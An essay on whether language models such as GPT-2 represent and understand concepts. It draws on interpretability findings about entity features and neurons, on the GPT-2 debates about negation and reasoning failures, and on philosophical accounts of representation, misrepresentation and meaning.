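Neuronpedia shows two conflicting automatic labels for the layer-0 "Watson" feature. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled it as responding to Mary Jane Watson from the Spider-Man comics, and GPT-4o-mini as responding to the Watson of the Sherlock Holmes stories. The tokens the feature promotes include "Holmes" and "Doyle", which support the second label, but also "IBM", which has a computer system called Watson, and "Granger", perhaps because Emma Watson played Hermione Granger. The simplest explanation is that the feature responds to the token "Watson", whoever is meant, and that each model based its label on a different Watson in the examples.

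By layer 10, after many layers in which attention can bring in context, one feature promotes "Rowling", "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" more strongly than "Harry" and "Potter". It fires on 0.22% of tokens, about ten times as often as the layer-0 Potter feature. A user's note on Neuronpedia says it fires in passages related to Harry Potter, often on the word before the one where we would expect it to fire. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it would make sense so near the output, where the model is about to predict the next word. The feature seems to encode the subject of Harry Potter, including the likelihood that a related name comes next. This is more than a response to the token "Potter", but it does not single out Harry from the other characters.

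The best candidate for a feature that encodes an individual character is at layer 8, in another dictionary of 24,576 features. Neuronpedia's label for it mentions Gandalf, and the tokens it promotes include "Gand", "alf", "Tolkien", "Hobbit" and "Bagg", the start of "Baggins". It fires on about one token in 3,600. Its direction is spread widely over the residual stream, and no single coordinate accounts for more than 0.8% of the total. The feature could still respond to Tolkien's world in general, since it also promotes tokens for the author and the hobbits. Testing this would require comparing its activations on passages about Gandalf with those on passages about Frodo or Saruman.

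A dictionary for the same layer with only 1,536 features contains one labelled as responding to descriptions of fictional characters, which fires about 30 times as often as the Gandalf feature. Neuronpedia lists the tokens it promotes, which are mostly closing brackets, along with "edit" and "Spoiler", so it may respond to the formatting of fan sites and wikis instead of to characters. It is therefore weak evidence that a small dictionary has one feature for all characters and a large one has a feature for each. The large dictionary also has a feature with a doubtful label. Neuronpedia labels it as responding to well-known characters from fantasy and science fiction, but it promotes "ategy", "anded", "icken" and "angers", which all complete words that begin with "Str".

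### Do larger dictionaries find the model's own units?

Even with correct labels, the features would depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features. If there were one correct list of features, a large enough dictionary should find all of them, and none should break down into simpler ones.

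The researchers tested the first condition by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, which means they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary, which had 768 features. Other features made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced similar ones, because they described the same information in more detail. When one broad feature becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary, researchers call it *splitting*.

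To test the second condition, the team trained another sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It described each feature using about four of 2,304 available parts. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The team attributes such combined features to the penalty on activity. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary may learn six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one may learn all nine combinations, so that only one feature has to be active each time. A Gandalf feature could likewise be a combination of "wizard", "Tolkien" and "old man" rather than a unit that GPT-2 itself uses.

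However, the parts explained on average only 55% of the variance in the features' directions. A description such as "famous German scientist" also fits Max Planck, so whatever distinguishes Einstein from Planck may be in the unexplained part. The result shows that entity features share components, but it does not rule out that each also contains something specific to its entity.

Another problem is *absorption*, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one in some cases. If the direction for Gandalf already includes what the "wizard" feature would contribute, the wizard feature may not activate when Gandalf appears, which reduces total activity. Someone who used the wizard feature to find every wizard would then miss famous ones that have their own features. Arora and colleagues count splitting and absorption among the reasons to prefer neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski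 did not see either in their transcoders, which are learned substitutes for feed-forward layers, unless they changed the training procedure.

Leask and colleagues suggest trying sparse autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is reasonable for detecting mentions of Gandalf, since a dictionary that does this well is useful whether or not its features are fundamental. It doesn't help us count the characters GPT-2 represents, because the count would change with the size of the dictionary.

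### The case for going back to neurons

Neurons have a clear advantage over learned features because they are part of the model, so researchers don't have to choose how many there are, and there is no reconstruction error. They had seemed too polysemantic to interpret, but recent work on newer models has made them look more usable.

In the verb agreement test described earlier, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were nearly enough to preserve the ability, and that ablating them nearly removed it. With the better of their two search methods, they found sets of neurons as small as the sets of sparse autoencoder features.

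They also asked the model's chat version for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The Dallas group has two neurons, one described as responding mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Yet changing this group's activations changed the model's top answer. When the researchers suppressed a separate group for Texas, the model named the capitals of other states. This is close to what we would expect from partial encoding, where the model uses neurons that respond to Dallas but none reserved for it.

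The descriptions come from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, in which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons in this model. For each neuron, they generated many candidate descriptions and kept the one that best predicted its activations. On a sample that people had also labelled, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. Some caution is still needed because the method, like OpenAI's, relies on the strongest activations, so a neuron described as responding to Houston could also fire moderately on Dallas.

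Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how many learned features correspond to single neurons. They counted a transcoder feature as a "neuron feature" if both its input and its output weights closely matched those of one neuron. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity. In Gemma 3 4B, they typically fired about a third as often as the matching neuron. Such a feature is roughly the neuron with most of its weaker activations removed, which fits the finding that neurons look more specific at their highest activations.

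The remaining features were less stable. When the researchers trained the same kind of transcoder twice from different random starts, most of the features that appeared both times were neuron features. Only about 22,000 features in a dictionary of a million recurred. This casts doubt on whether the others correspond to anything in the model, although some are clearly useful. For example, Gemma 3 4B has no neuron for the colour red in layer 22, but the transcoder found features for red by combining two to four polysemantic neurons. The researchers are uncertain how far the model itself represents such features.

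This case for neurons is weaker when it comes to names. Neuron features were rare in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. Models combine tokens into phrases in their early layers, and the search for entity cells found nearly all its candidates there. The study also did not test autoencoders trained on the residual stream, the kind that produced GPT-2's Gandalf feature. Finally, Llama and Gemma have gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model represent more features while keeping its neurons' activity sparse. GPT-2 has no gates, so its neurons may be harder to interpret than those in Llama and Gemma.

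## What could GPT-2 do with the concepts it had?

Neurons and features are hard to interpret, but anyone can check what GPT-2 writes. If GPT-2 has a concept of decapitation, for example, it should be able to define the word and draw conclusions from it. People argued over tests like this in 2019 and 2020, years before OpenAI labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons.

### Understanding from reading alone

In an online debate at the time, one defender of GPT-2 conceded that the model has no senses, so anything it writes about how things look or sound comes from other texts, and that it presumably has no conscious experiences. But the defender thought it would be too strict to require either for understanding. Someone who never fought in Vietnam can still understand the war in an abstract sense by reading about it.

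Because students can recite a textbook without understanding it, teachers test this abstract kind of understanding by asking for definitions, summaries, further details, new sentences that use a term, or answers in the student's own words. The defender claimed that GPT-2 could do all of this with a suitable prompt, and took this as a sign that the model connects its words to one another in the right ways.

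In the main example, GPT-2 XL received the sentence "Indiana Jones ducked as he entered the cave to avoid being decapitated", followed by the beginning of a definition of "decapitated". At each step, the program drew the next token at random from the ten the model rated most likely. Of the eleven definitions the defender listed, nine mention cutting or chopping and three mention killing, but only one mentions a head. One is about cutting a branch off a tree. The defender concluded that GPT-2's concept of decapitation was approximately right.

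When GPT-2 wrote its own sentences with "decapitate", they usually fitted killing and rarely mentioned heads either. This is weaker evidence of a gap, because a writer who uses the word doesn't need to say what was cut off. The experiment also lacks a control. The man in the prompt ducks, which suggests danger whatever the last word is, so "killed" may have come from the context. Replacing the last word with "electrocuted" would show how much "decapitated" contributes. The context is a less likely source of "cut off", since little else in the sentence suggests cutting.

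### Opposite sentences with similar probabilities

The same defender listed several things GPT-2 did badly, including telling a sentence from its opposite. For example, "People need to use their air conditioner on a hot day" becomes odd if either "hot" is changed to "lovely" or "need" to "don't need", but it makes sense again with both changes. A model that understood air conditioners should assign higher probabilities to the two sensible versions than to the two odd ones. According to the defender, GPT-2 tends to give a sentence and its opposite similar probabilities.

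The evidence for this came from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, who had language models choose the more sensible of two sentences. The choice was the sentence with the higher average log-probability per word:

score = [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)] / n

GPT-2 medium chose the correct sentence in 75% of simple pairs such as "I work 8 hours a day" and "I work 25 hours a day", compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

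The researchers then altered some of the pairs so that the other sentence became the right answer. For example, "People usually like wealth" makes more sense than "People hardly like wealth", but if we replace "like" with "hate" in both, the "hardly" version makes more sense. They called a model consistent if it got both the original and the altered pair right, or both wrong. The table shows the share of cases on which each model was consistent. It includes RoBERTa-large, which is about the size of GPT-2 medium but was trained on much more text.

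| How the researchers altered the pair | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | RoBERTa-large | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a key word | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Deleted a key word | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Replaced a key word | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Swapped two words | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

GPT-2 was therefore less consistent than chance on three of the four kinds of change. It often kept the same preference when the meaning was reversed. This does not mean it was usually wrong, since a model that always prefers "usually" to "hardly" is right about liking wealth and wrong about hating it, which makes half its answers correct but never consistent. Each figure comes from only 75 cases, and Zhou and colleagues did not test GPT-2 XL, which wrote the definitions of "decapitated" and may have done better.

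This also answers a reader of the defence who asked how GPT-2 could be more likely to write true sentences and still do worse than chance. The defender had noted that GPT-2 is more likely to write that polar bears are found in the Arctic than that they are found in the tropics, or that they are *not* found in the Arctic. "Found" is more common than "not found" in text generally, and a general tendency to write "found" gives the right answer about the Arctic and the wrong one about the tropics. GPT-2 connects polar bears to the Arctic, but its predictions depend much less on whether a sentence affirms or denies the connection.

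The defender suggested that GPT-2 has this problem because its training text contains only sentences that make sense, so it never learns to avoid nonsense. This can't be the whole explanation, because probabilities add up to 1 and training that makes the real next token more likely also makes the others less likely. Opposites are probably hard because they occur in the same surroundings. People paint walls both black and white, and an article about whether we need air conditioning uses much the same words whatever it concludes.

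Longer texts showed the same weakness. In *Can Language Models perform Abductive Commonsense Reasoning?* (2022), GPT-2 had to suggest what happened between Nikki wanting candy and later being very angry with her mother. The obvious guess is that her mother refused, but in every explanation GPT-2 generated, Nikki got the candy.

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect of the word "not" in GPT-2 small mainly to attention heads in layers 4 to 6. When the researchers switched off the most influential heads, the word they were testing became even less likely after a negation. They interpret this as a loss of sensitivity to negation, because they score a drop in a word's probability after "not" as an error. But such a drop is often correct, since "France" should be less likely after "Paris is not the capital of". A more natural reading is that these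 heads promote the affirmative answer despite the "not". On a separate set of more natural sentences, the effect was tiny and in the opposite direction.

### Two presidents and the same confidence about everything

GPT-2 also gave contradictory answers. When the defender asked it to name the current president of the United States, it mostly answered with variations on "Barack Obama", but after other prompts it wrote as if Donald Trump were president. Its training text spanned several years, so both answers had been true when someone wrote them. The defender pointed out that a person who noticed such a conflict would try to settle it, whereas GPT-2 has no mechanism for making its beliefs agree.

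This example is weaker evidence against understanding than it looks, because GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a page from 2015 should continue with "Obama". The prompt gave no date, so a fairer test would add one and check whether the answer changed. Another example from the debate is stronger evidence, because no date or context would make it consistent. GPT-2 wrote a sentence that began in favour of recycling, gave as the reason that recycling doesn't help the environment, and ended by opposing it.

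The defender also conceded that GPT-2's wording does not reflect how much information it has about a subject. It writes as confidently about obscure subjects as about familiar ones, and if the prompt is full of words like "perhaps", it keeps hedging even on familiar ones. Its probabilities often contain information that the wording leaves out. For example, if it gives "Obama" a probability of 50% and "Trump" 40%, the program draws one of the names and the finished sentence states it as fact.

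### Trophies, cookies and a man from Delphi

The scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus was much harsher in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020). He granted that GPT-2 was remarkably fluent and good at keeping to the characters in a passage, so if a story was about Chris and Terry, its continuation probably would be too. But he argued that the model could not follow what happened to them.

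Many of his tests described a simple situation and let GPT-2 finish the sentence. It gave a total of five for two trophies on a table plus one more, and 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie on each. GPT-2's accuracy on his own pilot benchmark was about 20.6%.

Marcus also tested how GPT-2 connects places to languages. It correctly completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and it did well with Rome and Shanghai too. He then tried five smaller places and counted only one success. The answers were "Creole" for Mykonos, "Spanish" for Figueres, Cleveland and Trenton, and "English" for Hamburg. But only "Creole" is clearly wrong. People from Cleveland rarely mention that they speak fluent English, and someone from Hamburg who is writing in English might well mention it.

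In a better test, the prompt described a man from Delphi and a woman from Venice, stated which country each place is in, and asked for the language the man most likely speaks. In three attempts, GPT-2 answered "Greek", "Latin" and "Coptic Arabic". It predicted that a language should come next, but did not reliably choose the right one even with Greece in the prompt.

Marcus's broader argument was a reply to Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who had said that perfect prediction of the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus answered that we constantly understand sentences we did not predict. Shakespeare's audience may not have expected him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they could follow him. This example shows that understanding doesn't require perfect prediction, but it doesn't refute Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would be enough for understanding.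 A model that always predicted the right number of trophies would have to keep track of them somehow. GPT-2's answer of five shows that its predictions were far from perfect, which is consistent with Sutskever's claim.

### Which disagreements were about the word?

Several people who replied to the defender accepted that GPT-2 could define words but denied that this was understanding. One argued that people who can define a concept can usually reason with it, which is why teachers' tests work. GPT-2 could define a concept without being able to reason with it, so passing such a test means less for GPT-2 than for a student. This person also worried that if we say GPT-2 "understands" language, many people will assume it can reason.

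The defender replied that teachers already have separate terms for these abilities. Bloom's taxonomy, a standard classification of learning goals, distinguishes comprehending an idea from applying or analysing it. The defender said GPT-2 could comprehend many ideas but was poor at deduction. When asked, the defender more or less agreed that GPT-2 comprehended "recycling" but not "in favour of" and "against", which it failed to treat as opposites. Both sides expected the same behaviour from GPT-2, so they disagreed mostly about the word "understanding". The worry that this word misleads people is a good reason to name the specific ability instead.

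Another critic said understanding should include knowing *why* one believes something and being able to act on that knowledge. GPT-2 might predict that polar bears live in the Arctic without knowing why it predicts this. The defender agreed that they saw the model similarly but used "understand" differently. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires such self-knowledge, and further tests of GPT-2 would not settle that.

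Marcus and the defender disagreed partly about facts. Marcus compared GPT-2 to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked mostly by matching keywords, and wrote that GPT-2 "just has a larger database". That claim is too strong, because GPT-2 has neurons whose activation depends on the preceding words and on the subject of a passage, which goes beyond matching keywords. Neither side measured how often GPT-2 succeeded on a large, random set of questions about concepts, so their examples could not show how reliable it was.

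They could also have disagreed about whether larger models would overcome these failures. Marcus thought GPT-2's weaknesses were a sign that it was time to consider other approaches. Marcus and Davis (2020) reported in MIT Technology Review that GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, still showed the kinds of failure he had described.

### How current models do

Language models have since become much better at most tests like these. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, averages 78% on four general benchmarks. One consists of school mathematics problems harder than counting trophies, and another, HellaSwag, asks how a described scene continues. GPT-2 medium scored 34% on a version of HellaSwag in 2019, where guessing would give 25%.

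Language models still make mistakes with negation. Yoon and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city but Madrid would be correct. Eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models tended to repeat an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. These questions are odd, and even a person might take the "not" for a slip, so the figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary conversation. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy also differed greatly depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" expressed the same negation.

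Training seems able to reduce this limitation in language models. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to make larger changes under negation when its original answer was more confident. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training, and from 47% to 85% on five others.

### Connections that don't reach the answer

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant connection. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which the models sometimes completed with "bird". The models scored the right answer above the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of prompts without a negation. Yet adding the negation shifted the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases. If it cuts the lead of "bird" over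 a correct answer from 4 to 1, for example, the model has responded to "cannot" but still gives the wrong answer.

The team traced many of these errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the concept even when the prompt negates it. Restricting attention in those layers raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on negated prompts from 45% to 66%. The model had processed the negation, but other parts of the network outweighed the result.

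So a model can have some of a concept's connections and lack others, and a connection can be too weak to decide the answer. GPT-2 XL connected "decapitated" to cutting much more reliably than to heads. Even a neuron that fired on every mention of Delphi and nothing else would not show whether GPT-2 connects Delphi to Greek, because that depends on what later layers do with the signal. Three sampled answers are also weak evidence, since "Greek" could be the most likely answer and still come up only once. A more informative test would be to change "man" to "woman" in the last sentence of Marcus's prompt, which makes Italian the right answer, and measure how far the probability of "Greek" falls.

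## Does detecting a concept amount to understanding it?

Suppose GPT-2 did have a perfect Harry Potter neuron, one that fired on every mention of him and on nothing else. It is tempting to conclude that the model understands who he is, at least a little. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A neuron in the model fires for Harry Potter.
2. So the model represents Harry Potter.
3. So the model has the concept of Harry Potter.
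4. So the model understands, at least partly, who he is.

The same argument seems to apply to a word processor. Its search function finds every occurrence of "Potter", and hardly anyone thinks it understands who Harry Potter is. Either one of the argument's steps fails, or a neuron does something that a text search doesn't. We can test the steps on three cases: the text search, a neuron that responds to wizard fiction (much like the role-playing neuron in GPT-2 small), and the neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that gives access to facts about Barack Obama.

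### Three conditions for representing something

Machine learning researchers often call any activation inside a model a "representation". In that sense, step 2 is true of every neuron and tells us nothing. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for states that help explain how a system performs a task. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that many of these philosophers accept and turned them into tests for language models:

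- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can be wrong about the property.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition, since philosophers disagree about the details.

Information comes in degrees. If Z is the property and h the activations, the mutual information between them is

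I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property, measured in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we have seen the activations. Take a collection in which half of the passages are about Harry Potter, so that we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. All of these passages contain "Potter", and so do a quarter of the others. A passage that matches the search then has an 80% chance of being about him, and a passage that doesn't match has none. The average uncertainty that remains is 0.45 bits, so the search carries 0.55 bits of information about a character it was never designed to find. In a language model, researchers can check for information with a probe, because a successful probe guarantees that the mutual information is above some minimum.

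To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers have to remove that information, leave the rest alone and check that the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" at a probability of 99% and "are" at 1%. If an intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99%, the intervention has changed something about tense, so the result isn't evidence that the model uses information about number. By this standard, reversing the Obama neuron had the right kind of effect, since it impaired recall about him and hardly anything else.

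### What would count as firing wrongly?

The third condition is harder to apply. Adams and Maher open an essay on the philosopher John Haugeland by distinguishing recognising something from merely responding to it. Only recognition can be mistaken. If a neuron fires on a passage about Beatrix Potter, it is unclear whether it has wrongly detected Harry Potter or correctly detected someone named Potter.

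Carrying information about a concept doesn't settle whether a model understands it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that smoke carries information about fire. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's early definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if, under suitable background conditions, its probability given the state is 1. If a neuron sometimes fires for Beatrix, then its firing never carried the information that the text was about Harry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes the same problem for a simple causal theory. Joan sees a small fox and believes there is a cat. If her belief represents whatever causes it, then it represents "a cat or a small fox" and is true. Every apparent error would then count as correct, which philosophers call the disjunction problem.

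Dretske's later solution was that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Feser (2010) explains this with a faulty doorbell. When it rings by itself, it still means that somebody has pressed the button, because its function is to indicate that. The doorbell has this function only because people gave it one, but Dretske thought that functions could also arise without anyone's intentions, through evolution or learning. In Stich's summary, if learning connects an internal state to behaviour *because* the state indicates something, then indicating that thing becomes the state's function.

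Training may give GPT-2's neurons functions, since it adjusts their weights to improve the model's predictions. A text search, by contrast, has only the functions people give it. If a search for "Potter" finds Beatrix Potter, the match is correct for someone who wants every occurrence of the name but a mistake for someone who wants passages about Harry Potter.

But appealing to functions doesn't always help, because it can be unclear what the function is. Dretske discussed marine bacteria with tiny internal magnets, which guide them away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. A bar magnet can send them the wrong way. When it does, the internal magnets are misrepresenting where safe water is if their function is to indicate that, but they are working perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. It is similarly unclear whether a Harry Potter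 neuron's function is to indicate the name or the character, because the two nearly always occurred together in training.

Harding tests for a representational error by changing the model's activations and checking its output. She imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

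To apply the test to a candidate Harry Potter neuron, researchers would give the model a passage about Beatrix Potter. Suppose the neuron fires and the model continues with "Hogwarts". The researchers would then reset the neuron to its usual value on unrelated text. If the model now continues with "Peter Rabbit", the firing was an error. If the model had already written "Peter Rabbit" while the neuron was firing, the firing did no harm, and "anyone called Potter" may better describe what the neuron detects. One reader proposed a similar test in the comments on *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I*, an online dialogue about whether a detector that fires for both a horse and a cow at night is broken. The reader would count the firing as mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal.

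Polysemantic neurons complicate this. Another commenter points out that a network could recognise objects perfectly with components such as "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", as long as it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Such a component makes no mistake when it fires for a submarine, because other components distinguish the submarine from the horse. If GPT-2 encodes Harry Potter across many neurons, only the whole pattern can misrepresent him. Harding likewise holds that patterns of activations, rather than single values, are what represent.

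*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to Harding's first two but drops the misrepresentation condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a particular kind of task. That may be right about representation in general, but step 2 claims that the model represents *Harry Potter*. Our best evidence for whether a neuron represents the name or the character comes from cases where one is present without the other.

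| | Carries information about | Something uses it | Can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search for "Potter" | The word, and to some extent Harry Potter | Only if a person or another program acts on the match | Only relative to what the user wants |
| Neuron for wizard fiction | The genre, and weakly Harry Potter | Probably, to predict the genre's vocabulary | About the genre, for example in a history of witch trials |
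| Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B | Barack Obama | Yes, to recall facts about him | Apparently untested |

The wizard neuron shows where step 2 most easily goes wrong. It fires for Harry Potter but may well represent a kind of story. The Obama neuron is a much better case, and Michelle Obama would be a good test for error. She shares Barack Obama's surname, but she was born in Chicago and he was born in Honolulu. If the neuron fires on her name, the model answers "Honolulu", and resetting the neuron corrects the answer, then the neuron represented Barack Obama when the name was Michelle's.

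### Having a concept of someone who doesn't exist

Whether representing Harry Potter amounts to having a concept of him depends on what concepts are. On *tracking* accounts, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed in great detail, having a concept of something means being able to recognise it as the same thing on different occasions and in different guises. What an inner signal is about depends on how the parts of the system that receive it respond. David Papineau illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean "leopard", "eagle" and "snake" because each response helps the monkeys survive when that predator is near. In GPT-2, the later layers correspond to the monkeys that hear the call. If they respond to a neuron by making "Hogwarts" and "Hermione" more likely where appropriate, this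 is a reason to say the neuron is about Harry Potter.

On *inferential* accounts, having a concept means being able to draw the right conclusions with it. Someone who can pick out every bachelor at a party but doesn't connect "bachelor" with "unmarried" lacks the concept. GPT-2 XL's grasp of "decapitated" would be partial on this view, since the definitions it gave usually mentioned cutting but rarely heads.

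Fictional characters are an awkward case for tracking, because there is no Harry Potter to track. *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I* raises the same difficulty about Santa Claus, since nothing can carry information about him by being correlated with him. A commenter replies that the concept is about a cultural idea. Anyone who thought Santa was green and hated fun would make bad predictions about what other people say. We can say the same of Harry Potter. Some philosophers go further and hold that fictional characters exist as abstract things that authors create by writing. On either view, GPT-2 could track Harry Potter by tracking what people write about him, so a model trained only on text may be better placed to track him than to track Barack Obama.

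A reader who has the concept of Harry Potter knows that he is fictional, and so draws different inferences about the story and the real world. In the story, he was born in 1980 and went to Hogwarts, but in reality he is a character who first appeared in 1997 and never attended any school. A model that completed sentences about the plot perfectly but also listed him among famous people born in 1980 would have tracked him well and misunderstood what he is. On an inferential account, this mistake can count as a gap in the model's concept, but it isn't clear that it must on a tracking account.

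Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a broader problem for Dretske's and Millikan's accounts: they have trouble with states that are wrong in the same way every time. In her example, objects could turn out to have no colours, so that our experience always misrepresents them. A textual example is the name "Frankenstein", which many people use for the monster although it belongs to the scientist who made it. If all of a model's training text made this mistake, a neuron that linked the name to the monster would improve the model's predictions. If training gives the neuron a function, that function would be to make this link, so under a tracking account it would not be an error, although readers of the novel would consider it one.

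The text search fails on both accounts. It can't find Harry Potter under the description "the Boy Who Lived", and it draws no inferences from a match. The Obama neuron does better at tracking, since most misspellings and rephrasings of his name led to the same neuron. But inferences, such as from Obama to his wife's name, depend on how the rest of the model uses the neuron's signal. If Qwen2.5-7B has a concept of Obama on the inferential account, the neuron is at most one part of it.

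### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols in an English rule book and passes out the symbols it tells him to, which happen to be excellent answers, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer also just manipulates symbols according to rules, so running a program can never be enough for understanding, however good the answers.

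According to the *systems reply*, the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese, and the man is only one component. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outside the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders say that the memorised program may be a second system inside his head, whose understanding he can't report. The *robot reply* adds cameras and arms to connect the symbols to things in the world. Searle answered that the cameras' signals would reach the man as more symbols.

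Another reply is that our intuitions about the room may be unreliable. If GPT-2 XL were the rule book, the man would need about 1.5 billion multiplications, one for each parameter, to produce a single token. At one per second, without sleep, this would take him about 48 years. It is hard to know what to expect to find in a system like that, and we can learn little about it from his boredom and confusion.

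Searle's Chinese room argument applies to every program, so no discovery about neurons can answer it. He could accept that GPT-2 has a perfect Harry Potter neuron and add the neuron's weights to the rule book. Discoveries about neurons matter more for a narrower worry, that good answers can come from the wrong sort of process. Grzankowski (2024) illustrates this worry in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* by retelling Searle's story with a carnival box, in which the man uses tables and a flowchart. Researchers can investigate whether a model's answers come from the wrong sort of process.

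Grzankowski compares this to Clever Hans, a horse in the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic. Asked for 7 times 2, Hans tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators put blinders on him and changed who asked the questions, and found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because he was picking up unintended cues. Grzankowski concludes that how a system completes a task matters for whether it is intelligent, so testing only a language model's answers, as many studies do, is the wrong method. Ablating neurons is a better one, because it can show whether an answer about Obama depends on anything specific to him.

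### Can text alone give meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020) made a related argument about language models in particular. They define meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a model trained only on text can't learn this relation because its training data contains only the words.

They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without ever seeing what they describe. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across bears or sticks and can't give useful advice.

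Harding surveys several replies. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) and Pavlick (2023) suggest that an internal state's meaning depends on its role, or how it interacts with the system's other states. A model could learn such roles from text. Pavlick adds that causal connections to the world determine what the words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that a model's words can refer to things because the model belongs to a community of speakers. This is also how most of us refer to Socrates, whom we know only through other people's words. Mollo and Millière (2023) think that roles alone can't determine what words refer to, but that newer training methods give models tasks that involve the world.

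The last of these replies doesn't apply to GPT-2, which was trained only to predict text. The other replies could apply, but they concern different things. If the community settles what "Harry Potter" refers to, GPT-2's sentences can be about him even if the model has learned almost nothing about him. Its words would then have meaning, but this wouldn't show how well the model understands them.

Bender and Koller's argument also seems weaker for Harry Potter than for bears. He is fictional, so people who know him only from the books aren't missing a better source. But they draw on their own experience of schools, scars and fear when they read, while GPT-2 has only text about those too.

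### Parts, wholes and the immune system

We normally say that people understand things, not that parts of them do. A woman may understand who Jennifer Aniston is, but the neuron in her hippocampus that responds to photographs of Aniston doesn't. So critics are right that a neuron in GPT-2 only computes a weighted sum and can't understand anything, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 understands nothing.

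Part of a system may represent something that the system as a whole has no concept of. The human immune system can detect the measles virus and use this information to fight it. It can also attack harmless things by mistake, such as pollen in people with hay fever. A toddler's immune system therefore meets something like all three conditions for representing measles, but the toddler has no concept of measles.

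The four-step argument depends on ignoring this difference. Most of the evidence for step 2 shows that a *part* of the model represents something, while step 3 is about the model as a whole. Harding limits her account to what components of a system represent. To move from a claim about a part to a claim about the whole, we would need evidence that the rest of the system can use the part's signal for many different purposes. The immune system's signals do little besides control the immune response. The Obama neuron has more varied effects, since injecting it can help Qwen2.5-7B answer different kinds of question about Obama. A neuron that only raised the probability of the token "Obama" would be more like the antibody.

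### Three kinds of understanding

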